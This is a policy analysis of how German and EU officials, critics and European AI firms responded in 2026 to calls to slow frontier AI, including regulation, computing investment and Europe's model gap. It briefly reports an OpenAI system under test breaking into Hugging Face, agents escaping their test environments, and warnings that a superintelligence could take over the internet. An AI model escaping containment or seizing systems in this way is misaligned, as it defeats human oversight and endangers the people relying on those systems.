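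At the end of July, in a Reuters interview about the OpenAI break-in, Wildberger again urged Europe to become self-sufficient faster. The ministry drew the same lesson from the June order, in which the American government withheld AI, and from the July disclosure that an American company had lost control of it. In September the ministry applied that lesson again in its answer to Amodei, although his proposal raised a different question.

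The policy predates these events. In November 2025, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a summit in Berlin on European digital sovereignty.

### Jarzombek on rules and data centres

The day after the ministry's statement, its parliamentary state secretary, Thomas Jarzombek, explained the thinking more bluntly on the radio station WDR 5. Jarzombek, who belongs to Wildberger's party, the Christian Democrats (CDU), said the United States and China were the players. Because Europe had no models as powerful as theirs, he said, it was now "something between moderator and playing field", according to a report by the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung (*Staatssekretär*).

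He blamed this on the EU and large companies. The EU, he said, had concentrated too much on regulation, and its AI Act was very complicated and had not attracted AI developers to Europe. Large companies had invested too little in European data centres, which he considered important for sovereignty.

The absence of new developers does not show that the AI Act has failed, because legislators wrote it to make AI safe and protect people's rights. The Act could still have driven some developers away, which would support Jarzombek's wider point, but he gave no example in the interview. The digital ministry gave one in a speech on the EU's AI rules to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The text, published by the German government, describes a business whose first customer was an American company. The speaker said the product worked no better in the United States, but the legal framework there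 was faster and the product was simpler to put to use.

In the same speech, the speaker called AI "perhaps the" opportunity for Germany and asked whether Germany and Europe would set the pace or be driven along by others. The speaker also wanted European AI for a reason unrelated to access or growth. Because AI reasons, plans and acts, the speaker argued, the values that developers build into it determine whose interests it serves and whose power it strengthens. On that view, a country that uses only foreign models also imports other people's judgements, even if it never loses access to those models.

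Two days after his WDR interview, Jarzombek went further, telling the Berlin station rbb that there was no single, easy solution to the dangers of AI. He added that if a superintelligence in the United States took over the whole internet, as some had warned, "certainly no European law" could change or stop that, according to rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium*. That warning resembles Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents seizing the internet.

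His remark completes the German argument against restraint at home. In this argument, the danger comes from models that Europe does not build, so slowing Europe's own development would reduce its sovereignty without making anyone safer. This is a persuasive case against a European halt, but it is too sweeping as a judgment on European law, because Jarzombek chose a takeover example in which the disaster has already happened. A law can apply earlier, for instance by requiring a company to test a model before selling it in Europe. The example also does not show how much the AI Act already requires.

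Jarzombek added that Wildberger had pressed hard for international monitoring. Berlin therefore prefers rules that also bind American and Chinese developers, while Europe builds up its own industry. Until there is a global agreement, the AI Act is Europe's main law for frontier models, yet the ministry's state secretary had just described it as an obstacle.

### What Germany has committed

At the end of September, Wildberger again warned of Germany's growing dependence on American AI companies, in *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). He presented his response at the federal government's Digital Summit in Berlin in early November, seven weeks after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. He wanted Germany to become an "AI country" by 2030, with both speed and public trust, according to Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026).

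Under the plan, Wildberger wants Germany to quadruple its computing power for AI by 2030, according to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026), an article written with AI assistance. From 2026, that means doubling roughly every two years. This would bring Germany closer to the leading countries only if they expanded more slowly, and the final capacity is hard to judge without knowing the starting point.

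By November, the government was also offering to supply some of the demand itself as an anchor customer, a large and reliable buyer whose orders make it worthwhile for others to build. In September, Jarzombek had asked companies to do this, so that Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and others would build the data centres that Germany needs. He thought the EU's programme of "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, would not be enough, because state projects tend to be complicated and slow.

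Much of the money is private. In November 2025, Telekom and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced a data centre in Munich costing about €1 billion, with up to 10,000 AI chips. That same month, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, announced an €11 billion data centre in Lübbenau, south-east of Berlin. It has since announced another near Rostock that will also cost billions, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

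Merz opened the supercomputer JUPITER, which contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips, in Jülich in September 2025. Building and running it costs about €500 million. The EU pays half, and the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. Scientists use it for climate simulation and other research as well as for AI, so only part of its capacity serves the aim the ministry cited against Amodei's call to slow AI.

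These investments do not closely match the argument from June. The American order withdrew two models, and a German data centre could not have replaced them without another good model to run. Large models do need data centres for training and use, but Germany has a numerical target only for computing power. For the models themselves, the ministry expressed just a long-term hope in its July statement. The chips are also American, so Washington could apply export controls to them too.

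### Critics in Germany

German critics of the government disagreed with one another, and few of them called for a halt. The objection closest to Amodei's concern came from Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg. In Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026), published on 16 September, she said that slowing AI was not enough and that developers first had to make it safer. She accused the companies of negligence. She is stricter than Amodei in wanting safety to come first, while he would let progress continue as safety work catches up. Her objection also applies however the German debate about speed is settled, since a country can be negligent whether it builds its own AI quickly or slowly.

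A more practical proposal came from Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who became managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, an IT research institution in Potsdam, in August after serving on the board of the German railway company. She called for an inspection body for the American technology companies and for their bosses to open up the "black box" of AI, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026). Her proposal is close to Amodei's plan for independent evaluators and compatible with everything the ministry said on 14 September. Berlin could have supported outside inspection in America without giving up any European development.

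Other doubts concerned the motives of the companies calling for a slowdown. In the Weizenbaum-Institut interview *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets form, discusses the apparent contradiction of companies asking for rules that could restrict them, and the economic and political interests behind the request. Suspicion of these motives may justify either Germany's refusal to slow down at the request of American market leaders or stricter public rules in place of ones that those leaders helped to design.

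By the November summit, critics had turned to what the government itself was doing with AI. In *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, a sharply critical article for the Catholic news agency KNA, Menhard (2026) writes that the organisers either did not invite civil society groups or moved them to side events. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, told her that an event almost entirely about AI left too little room for ordinary questions, such as whether people can reach public offices online and whether those offices protect their privacy. Jutta Horstmann, speaking for the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, thought it right for politicians to steer the subject but complained that the summit had treated it with little substance and no positive vision of how AI could serve society.

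The government had two answers to people who wanted more caution. In September, Jarzombek said that Germany could do little alone about a danger arising in America. Wildberger gave the other answer in his keynote on the second day of the summit. According to Menhard, he placed those who point to the risks of AI, or ask whether it does what its makers promise, in "Team Nein" (Team No), and invited everyone to join him in "Team Ja" (Team Yes). Simon and Gerd tom Markotten fit neither team, because they want AI in Germany but also want somebody to inspect it. Wildberger's division is also hard to reconcile with his own ministry's statement of 14 September, in which it took the developers' warnings very seriously.

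## The European Commission's case for safety rules and a paced frontier

The European Commission wants both more AI in Europe and more proof that the technology is safe, so it fits neither of Wildberger's teams. On 14 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU favours AI innovation and that companies that want to operate there have to prove their services are safe for citizens. He also said that the EU is at the forefront of AI regulation and would not lower its standards. The remarks about regulation and standards do not appear in Reuters' first dispatch, which The Jerusalem Post ran that day, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the demand for proof.

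Two days later, von der Leyen explained this position by arguing that safety rules help Europe to use AI. In the European Commission's leaflet on her speech, she calls herself an optimist about AI and adds, "Without addressing these risks, we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities."

### What Regnier meant by proof

Reuters paraphrased Regnier, so it is unclear whether he was describing a duty in EU law or making a political demand. A second report suggests a legal duty. Odoğlu (2026), in *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine güvenlik yükümlülüğü hatırlatması*, writes that companies are obliged ("yükümlü") to prove that the AI systems they put on the European market are safe. The headline calls the statement a reminder, which implies that the duty already exists. But a Turkish editor may have chosen that word, just as an editor at The Jerusalem Post may have chosen "demands".

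Regnier's work earlier that month is better evidence for interpreting his answer to Amodei's essay. On 1 September the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that Regnier described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright. He was already explaining to reporters how the Commission checks on AI companies, and his answer to Amodei reads most naturally as a continuation of that work.

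The Commission is proposing a new requirement to prove safety in its plans for protecting children online. In the leaflet, it promises to "reverse the burden of proof", so that platforms will have to prove that they are safe for children. The promise is tied to a bill, the EU Kids Act, which the Commission is due to adopt on 17 September. The Commission announces no such bill for frontier models, so either Regnier believed that the AI Act already requires proof of safety, or he described the law as stricter than its text.

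Whatever its legal basis, his condition concerns entry to the European market. A company that had to gather evidence before each European launch would launch later in Europe, but it could still build more capable models at full speed and use them internally. The OpenAI system was being tested when it broke into Hugging Face. A rule about services for citizens does not obviously address an incident like that, but slower development might.

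### Virkkunen on rules and lawsuits

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, defended the EU's approach in early September, before Amodei published his essay. She was in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, for a meeting of innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Her American host, Michael Kratsios, had just launched the Carolina Principles, which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

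Virkkunen told Axios that the United States was arriving at similar protections anyway. She called the practical differences "not so big", because America often regulates through court cases where Europe regulates in advance. She also said that individual states had hundreds of rules. Stan tests her claim against Meta's August settlement with 51 attorneys general, in which the owner of Facebook and Instagram agreed to block teenagers overnight and limit them to two hours a day. The Kids Act deals with much the same problem through legislation.

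Her comparison works well for harms like these, which build up slowly and which a court can order a company to stop. It works less well for the dangers that worry Amodei, because a lawsuit normally follows the damage and no settlement could undo the takeover of the internet that he fears. If those dangers are real, regulating in advance is a large advantage, and Virkkunen understated it. She may have had a diplomatic reason, since she was speaking at a summit whose hosts were campaigning against new rules.

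### The call to pace the frontier

Von der Leyen went further in her State of the Union address in Strasbourg on 16 September. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), a 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission established the address, which the EU treaties do not require. It serves to make the Commission accountable to members, who can therefore ask her next year what became of the plans she announced.

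According to Soares and Jahangir, she described AI that improves itself as a growing danger and said that the most advanced models might allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Her main reason for acting was what the companies themselves had said. She told members that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to slow down, and concluded, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

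AI companies did not all want a slowdown. The day before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that competition already gives them an incentive to build safely, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies that did want a slowdown were also the ones with a lead to protect. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Von der Leyen's better argument was that agents had escaped their test environments, because those incidents happened regardless of the companies' motives.

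She proposed a discussion with the major AI companies on how public authorities could support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier. Stanciuc notes that she gave no date and named no companies. Under this plan the companies would set the pace with the authorities' help, whereas in Regnier's statement they have to satisfy the authorities. The Commission would also be hosting companies it supervises, since it already has enforcement powers over their models.

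The Commission could give the companies guidance they need on what safety coordination it would accept under EU competition law. That would probably do more to pace AI development than a meeting.

Von der Leyen also promised to "step up together" with like-minded partners, naming Canada and the United Kingdom, on model evaluation, verification, early warning and AI security. Amodei's plan depends most on verification. In the same speech, she proposed making Canada the first associate member of the EU, with a technology alliance as part of the arrangement. She did not name the United States among these partners. President Trump had shown little sympathy for the technology executives' warnings, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weniger Tempo bei KI* (2026), which presents her speech as a stand against him.

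She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, found her unusually direct about the risks. But he thought Brussels had still not set clear red lines, arranged for outsiders to evaluate the strongest systems, or explained credibly how Europe would respond if nobody could show that a system remains under human control. That last gap also weakens Regnier's condition, because companies do not know what will happen if they cannot supply the proof it demands.

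Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, found it ironic that the Commission was praising guardrails after it had, in his view, teamed up with the technology industry to deregulate. In the same speech, von der Leyen credited her 12 simplification packages, which cover much more than AI, with cutting administrative burdens by around €17 billion a year. Less paperwork does not necessarily mean less safety, but Regnier's promise not to lower standards is hard to assess while the Commission is simplifying the rules that contain them.

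### Parliament's response and the joint call of 22 September

Members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's vision a mixed response. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics noted that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe.

This is a strong objection to a European policy of pacing, because the EU has no practical means of making an American company train its next model more slowly. It is a weaker objection to safety rules, because the same companies want European customers, and Regnier's condition makes use of that. The condition's effect depends on whether a company would rather change how it works than delay or withhold a product in Europe.

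On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint statement by the European Commission and the leaders of 21 countries, who want tests of frontier AI to be compulsory and suggest that an international body might oversee the technology (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). This was a considerable step for the Commission, since six days earlier von der Leyen had offered to support what the industry was already doing. The statement answers part of Uuk's complaint about independent evaluation, although it does not bind any company. It is also closer to Regnier's demand for proof than to pacing, because a company could still release a successor a month after a model passes its test.

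### Gaining from AI without building the frontier

People were still arguing in October about another part of the speech, in which von der Leyen said that Europeans do "not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. She thought European companies could excel at using AI in factories, hospitals, agriculture and autonomous driving. She promised November initiatives in sectors where Europe has the data, including advanced manufacturing, defence and space. B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026) adds that the EU wants AI to be kinder to the climate.

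A year earlier, in her *State of the Union 2025 Address*, von der Leyen (2025) had told the same chamber that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". She also said that the EU was investing massively in gigafactories, where start-ups could develop and train their next generation of models. Soares and Jahangir call the difference between the two speeches a major shift.

The shift is smaller than those two sentences suggest. "A European AI" does not have to be a frontier model, and many hospitals could manage with one that is a year behind. Von der Leyen had already favoured adoption in February 2025, when she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that bringing AI into particular industries "should be Europe's focus" and rejected advice to chase other countries' strengths. But she also insisted that the race was far from over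 and that global leadership was "still up for grabs". In 2026 she emphasised using AI just as much, but told Europeans that they could do without the frontier.

Her claim assumes that Europeans will still be able to buy the best models, which the American order in June had made less certain. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, said that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. She thinks Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applied AI, but does not have to win the race to build the largest models. Expertise also matters for the safety half of the speech, because evaluating frontier models with Canada and the United Kingdom requires people who understand how such models work, and many of those people learn this by building them.

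European AI companies joined the argument in October. According to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese report based on Politico, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote a widely shared article whose title translates roughly as "Build or surrender". He warned that if Europe only built applications on foreign models, it would be left with the scraps and a serious trade imbalance. Jarek Kutylowski, who heads the German translation company DeepL, said businesses now spend on AI models some of the money they used to pay software engineers. He argued that without European models, part of that money goes to the United States.

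Max Junestrand, chief executive of the Swedish legal AI company Legora, agreed with von der Leyen. He thought it very unrealistic to try to build a competitive frontier laboratory now and wanted Europe to use its resources to get value from the technology. Each man's view suits his business, since Mistral and DeepL develop models and Legora sells a service to lawyers. Kutylowski's point about engineers' pay is still worth taking seriously, because it bears on von der Leyen's claim that Europe could gain the largest share of the value without building frontier AI.

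观察者网 presents her as wanting Europe to give up trying to catch the leaders. The September sentence does not say that, and the Commission's spending does not suggest it either. At the end of July, the Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven AI computing centres. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is also training a frontier model that will be open to all of Europe and work in every official EU language.

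### Whether the Commission changed its mind

Regnier took no position on the pace of AI development in the remarks that Reuters reported on Monday, but on Wednesday the Commission's president wanted it to slow down. This does not necessarily mean that Amodei's essay changed the Commission's mind.

The essay did influence her language. She used its phrase and relied on the chief executives, two of whom, Altman and Musk, had publicly backed Amodei only on 12 September. In late August, three weeks before the speech, she had instead called AI "an economic and technological battle", according to The National (2026), and said European businesses were adopting it about as fast as their American competitors and now needed to scale up.

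Von der Leyen did not reverse the Commission's position on Wednesday, because Regnier had not opposed a slowdown on Monday. She also kept the AI Act. Her August remarks were largely about businesses using AI, and she still wanted more of that in September. Faster adoption of current models is compatible with developers taking longer over the next ones.

Alternatively, market rules and a slower frontier may always have been parts of one policy. On the day the essay appeared, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, argued that Europe had turned much of what Amodei was asking for into law in August 2025. If so, von der Leyen only had to attach his phrase to existing rules. Her line about unlocking AI's possibilities by addressing its risks also supports this reading.

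That account is too strong, though, because rules on testing a model do not limit how soon a more capable one arrives. Neither the leaflet nor the passages that Soares and Jahangir quote explain how pacing would fit with the AI Act, for example whether the Commission would treat a company's decision to slow down as evidence of safety. The texts fit a simpler account, in which the Commission kept its market rules and added a second aim in September. Its only new instrument for that aim was an invitation to talk. The aim was new since August but compatible with what Regnier had said on Monday.

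### Where Brussels and Berlin part

The reports of the speech agree that von der Leyen wanted a slowdown. Reuters, in البيان's *المفوضية الأوروبية تؤيد إبطاء تطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي وتدعو مختبرات لمحادثات حول المخاطر* (2026), describes her as backing calls to slow the development of advanced AI, and nobody seems to have misread that as a call for a halt. Her position is therefore compatible with Berlin's if the German ministry was rejecting only a halt in Europe. If the ministry was rejecting "Drosselung" (throttling), as dts wrote in its headline, the two openly disagreed within 48 hours.

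Berlin and the Commission both took the developers' warnings about risks seriously. The German ministry said it was following global AI development very closely and endorsed international coordination, according to 凤凰网. But Berlin wanted the United States and China involved in oversight, while von der Leyen began with countries that already agreed with her.

The clearest disagreement is about European law. Von der Leyen presented the AI Act as crucial the day after Jarzombek criticised it on the radio. He judges the Act by whether it attracts developers and could stop a catastrophe already under way, while she judges it by whether it restrains companies beforehand. Her test is closer to the purpose of a safety law. His complaint about complexity could still be right, and it gives the Commission a reason to simplify the rules without weakening them.

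The Commission and Wildberger's ministry use similar language about sovereignty but draw different conclusions. After the June order, Virkkunen said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). Both are also paying for computing power. But the ministry counts developing AI in Europe as part of sovereignty and hopes for European models in the long term, whereas von der Leyen thinks Europe can benefit greatly from frontier models that others build.

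Von der Leyen does not reason this way about other imports. In the same address she called Europe's reliance on China for more than 80% of many critical raw materials a dangerous dependency, and announced a European corporation to buy and stockpile what industry needs. A stockpile would not work for a frontier model that runs on an American company's servers, because the company can withdraw access at any time. If she wants Europe to rely on such models, she needs some other protection against losing them. Berlin has at least suggested developing European models, although it has done little yet to produce them.

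## Would a slowdown reduce or deepen Europe's dependence on American AI?

European technology companies also responded to Amodei that week, and most of those Reuters quoted thought a slowdown would help the Americans. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) quotes Mistral's statement that "some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position". Mistral accused these incumbents of pushing for rules designed to favour them over competitors, and said the risks had been clear for months.

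The objection would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Europe relies heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and European developers hope to end that reliance by catching up. The leading companies can accept a slower race because they already have the best models. If everyone has to keep to the pace those companies agree on, nobody can overtake them. Smaller companies might also have to meet safety standards that the leaders had written together under the antitrust waiver Amodei wants.

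Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, calls the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He objects to a handful of large companies deciding what counts as dangerous, choosing the inspectors and asking for an exemption from competition law. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, thinks the Americans want to keep others dependent on their services. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, described the plan as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place".

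Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted the industry to accelerate but endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators. A European company can therefore accept independent evaluation and still oppose a slowdown.

### Who would have to slow down

Lescure's complaint assumes that the limits would apply to companies that trail the leaders. If they apply only at the frontier, a European developer can continue at full speed and close the gap. It ought to welcome such a plan, since its strongest competitors would give up part of their lead and ask for nothing in return.

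Mistral may have objected because it expected the limits to apply to it eventually. This explanation best fits its complaint about rules that favour incumbents. Mistral may also have doubted that the Americans would slow down, or feared that talk of slowing would weaken political support for European AI.

Amodei's proposals mostly support the narrower reading. In September he asked frontier companies to coordinate. Anthropic's June essay, as quoted by Felstead, also referred to an option to slow or pause "frontier AI development". In his January essay, Amodei repeatedly insisted that regulation should place fewer burdens on young companies that are not at the frontier, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

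The legislation he outlined in November, however, covers companies "at or near" the frontier, so its effect on European developers depends largely on how a law defines "near". Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs, had warned in September that "arbitrary thresholds" would chill open innovation near the frontier. European developers have more to fear from a fixed threshold, such as the set amount of computing power in Amodei's June proposal for testing, than from the principle of pacing. A fixed threshold would eventually cover every company that keeps improving, even if the leaders were by then far ahead. A threshold that rises with the best models would exempt most of the companies behind them.

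### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a European developer would need nine months at the normal pace to reach where the leaders are today. The leaders then run at half pace for 12 months, making six months of normal progress. The new gap is nine months plus six, minus the progress the European developer makes in that time.

| European developer's situation | Leaders gain | It gains | Gap after 12 months |
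|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full pace | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Half its progress depends on frontier advances, and that half slows too | 6 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Has to observe the same limits | 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Without a slowdown, the leaders and a European developer would each make 12 months of progress in a year, and the gap would stay at nine months. If the same limits applied to both, the European developer would therefore end up no further behind, although it would lose a chance to catch up. The gap would grow only if the limits slowed the European developer more than the leaders, which could happen because a small company has fewer people to spare for evaluators and paperwork. If it gained only four months during the year while the leaders gained six, it would finish 11 months behind.

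The gap shrinks by the length of the slowdown, times the fraction by which the leaders slow down, times the share of the follower's progress that does not depend on the leaders. In the middle row, that is 12 × ½ × ½, or three months. If all of the follower's progress depended on the leaders, the gap would not shrink, even if the follower faced no limits.

In a longer slowdown, a follower working at full pace would catch up after 18 months, and then the limits would apply to it too. Anthropic's own measures so far amount to a delay of weeks or a few months, so they would narrow the gap by no more than that.

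### How far behind Europe's best model is

Mistral Large 4 is the best test of the nine-month assumption. Mistral released a preview on 6 October and published the weights at the end of the month. The model ranked as the best from outside the United States and China in independent tests (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Mistral's best model is still far behind the Americans. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives it 26 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of skills such as programming, office work and physics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a French news report. But Mistral has improved quickly, since its next-best model, Medium 3.5, scores only 5.

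The size of the gap depends on the test. In early October the preview scored 38 on an older version of the index, which put it 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Artificial Analysis then changed the index so that 60% of the tests were private or had secret answers, and the preview fell to 25. Eleven other models with published or promised weights also lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5's score stayed the same. Developers cannot prepare a model for questions they have not seen, so the older scores may have overstated the abilities of the trailing models.

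Mistral was more generous in its October announcement, saying that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) from the United States or Europe. On the revised index, the preview only tied with Meta's Muse Spark Open. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) describes Large 4 in its subtitle as "Big, Open and Mid-Pack". The model does better in cybersecurity, where 商傳媒 reports a score of 82% on one test involving software vulnerabilities.

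Europe's lag is probably longer than four months, and nine is a reasonable guess, though index points do not convert neatly into months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Since January 2026, it finds, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Europe's lag is likely longer than that because Large 4, Downing reports, scored below open models from four Chinese companies, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

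Even the four-month figure may be too low. Epoch AI puts the average gap over the same period at eight points on its capabilities index. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. Eight points is also about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two AI answers. In March 2026, the top tier consisted of four American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) and two Chinese companies (Alibaba and DeepSeek).

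### Money and computing power

The illustration also assumes that a European developer can match the leaders' normal pace, which takes money and chips. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, more than 13 times Europe's $21 billion, according to Stanford figures that 观察者网 cites.

Mistral has raised a lot by European standards. In September 2025 it secured about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion, according to Kaufmann's *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (2026). A year later it raised €3 billion, and its valuation passed €21 billion. But that round is a small fraction of what American AI companies attract in a year.

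Computing power is scarce too. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Germany's JUPITER has about six times as many chips, but they are of a different generation and many scientists share them. Mistral plans to increase its capacity sixfold within a year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A report by Axe Compute, an American company that rents out AI chips, ranks the United States first in computing power and China second, with the EU far behind, according to 观察者网.

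Public projects are running late. At the end of October the EU body running the €30 billion AI gigafactory programme extended the deadline for member states' bids a second time, because governments needed longer to approve their budgets. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, said countries that miss their own deadlines should stop accusing the EU of missing its chance. Data centres already use 3% of the EU's electricity, so any large expansion also needs more power.

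A slowdown in America would make these obstacles less damaging, though it would not remove any of them. Suppose the European developer in the illustration manages only three-quarters of the normal pace, making nine months of progress in a year. Without a slowdown, its gap would grow from nine months to 12. With the leaders at half pace, the gap would shrink to six. Whether the developer works at the normal pace or three-quarters of it, the slowdown would leave the gap six months smaller than it would otherwise be, provided that the developer's progress does not depend on the leaders' progress.

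### How much followers learn from the leaders

That proviso is the hardest part to measure. Followers read the leaders' research and copy methods that work. Some also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Followers' programmers can also use the leaders' models to write code.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, offer a partial test. OpenAI introduced the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Chinese developers would have fallen another eight points behind each year if they had stayed at 6, but a version of DeepSeek's R1 released in May 2025 came within a point of OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. Followers sped up when the leaders did, which suggests that they had learned a good deal from the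 leaders, though better chips and growing investment could also have sped up both groups.

Following the leading AI companies can also be cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nearly six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5, although Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. This is somewhat encouraging for European companies with far less money than OpenAI.

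If followers learn this much, a slower frontier should eventually slow them too, as in the middle row of the table, though probably not at once. A developer nine months behind still has nine months of the leaders' advances to learn from, and the shortage of newer ones would slow it only as it got close to the leaders. In a one-year slowdown without limits on followers, a European developer that could sustain its normal pace would therefore probably finish three to six months behind.

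That range assumes followers can still see what the leaders are doing. Anthropic has already had METR redact findings that might help other developers go faster, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models. Followers cannot study models kept inside the company. If the leaders kept improving such models while releasing less, the gap between public models would narrow, and Europe could be further behind than any index showed.

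Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, which means it did not start from someone else's finished model. It could still have used other companies' published methods, so the statement does not settle how dependent Europe is.

### Having a frontier model and having secure access to one

Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that a digitally sovereign country has substantial capabilities of its own in key technologies and can freely choose where to buy the rest. A slowdown could help Europe with capabilities, but it would do almost nothing for its freedom to choose, which depends on who holds a model's weights, who runs the servers and which government can give orders to both. The pace at which Anthropic's models were improving made no difference in June, when Washington had two of them withdrawn.

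Arthur Mensch's essay of 15 October is mostly about this second problem. Constantin reports his argument that the owner of a closed model sets its price, decides what customers may do with it and chooses which versions stay available. *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay from 虎嗅网, explains that the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, so depending on a model is riskier than depending on the internet. These complaints would apply equally to an American model that improved half as fast.

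Published weights offer a more direct remedy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. Mistral advertises running the model on the customer's own servers as "sovereign AI". Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence thinks a European provider can compete on control of data and infrastructure without overtaking the Americans in the short term.

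Some customers want the control without having to use a European model. In October the Berlin search engine company Ecosia dropped Mistral for other open models that performed better. Its chief executive, Christian Kroll, said he was disappointed with Mistral's quality and had run into repeated technical problems. 虎嗅网 describes what appears to be the same switch, to the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi on European servers, and reports it halved the customer's costs.

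Such a customer is safe from an American cut-off but depends on Chinese developers for the next version and its licence. Those developers may not always publish the weights of their best models. At the end of October, Moonshot had not released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Le Fil IA.

A slowdown would indirectly help with access. A company that loses an American model needs a substitute, and is harmed less if that substitute is three months behind instead of nine. Europe would also have more time to build data centres to run substitutes. Both benefits depend on European developers continuing at full speed, so anyone in Europe who supports slowing frontier development has a reason to oppose limits on companies that trail the frontier.

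### Whether Europe could slow AI at all

Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, called the debate "irrelevant" for European companies because they first have to catch up. Epoch AI's record largely supports him, since a European halt at any time since 2023 would not have directly held back any frontier model.

Jo Caudron, a Belgian author on technology and geopolitics, argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Europe should work steadily towards the most useful AI instead of rushing to build the most powerful. He is answering *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June in which the EU nearly breaks up because it invested too little in AI. Caudron dismisses the fear that whoever builds the strongest models will dominate Europe, because he thinks no superpower could use them as weapons without bringing down the world order. His argument addresses deliberate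 attacks by governments but not accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and it gives American companies no reason to slow down.

Mensch gave EU leaders the opposite advice in Dublin on 13 November, at their first meeting devoted to AI. He told them that Europe had the technology and talent to lead and now needed speed, capital and coordination, according to 观察者网. He said decisions in the next two years would shape the industry for a decade. The leaders also heard from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI, as they discussed how to balance Europe's ambitions in AI with protecting people from its risks.

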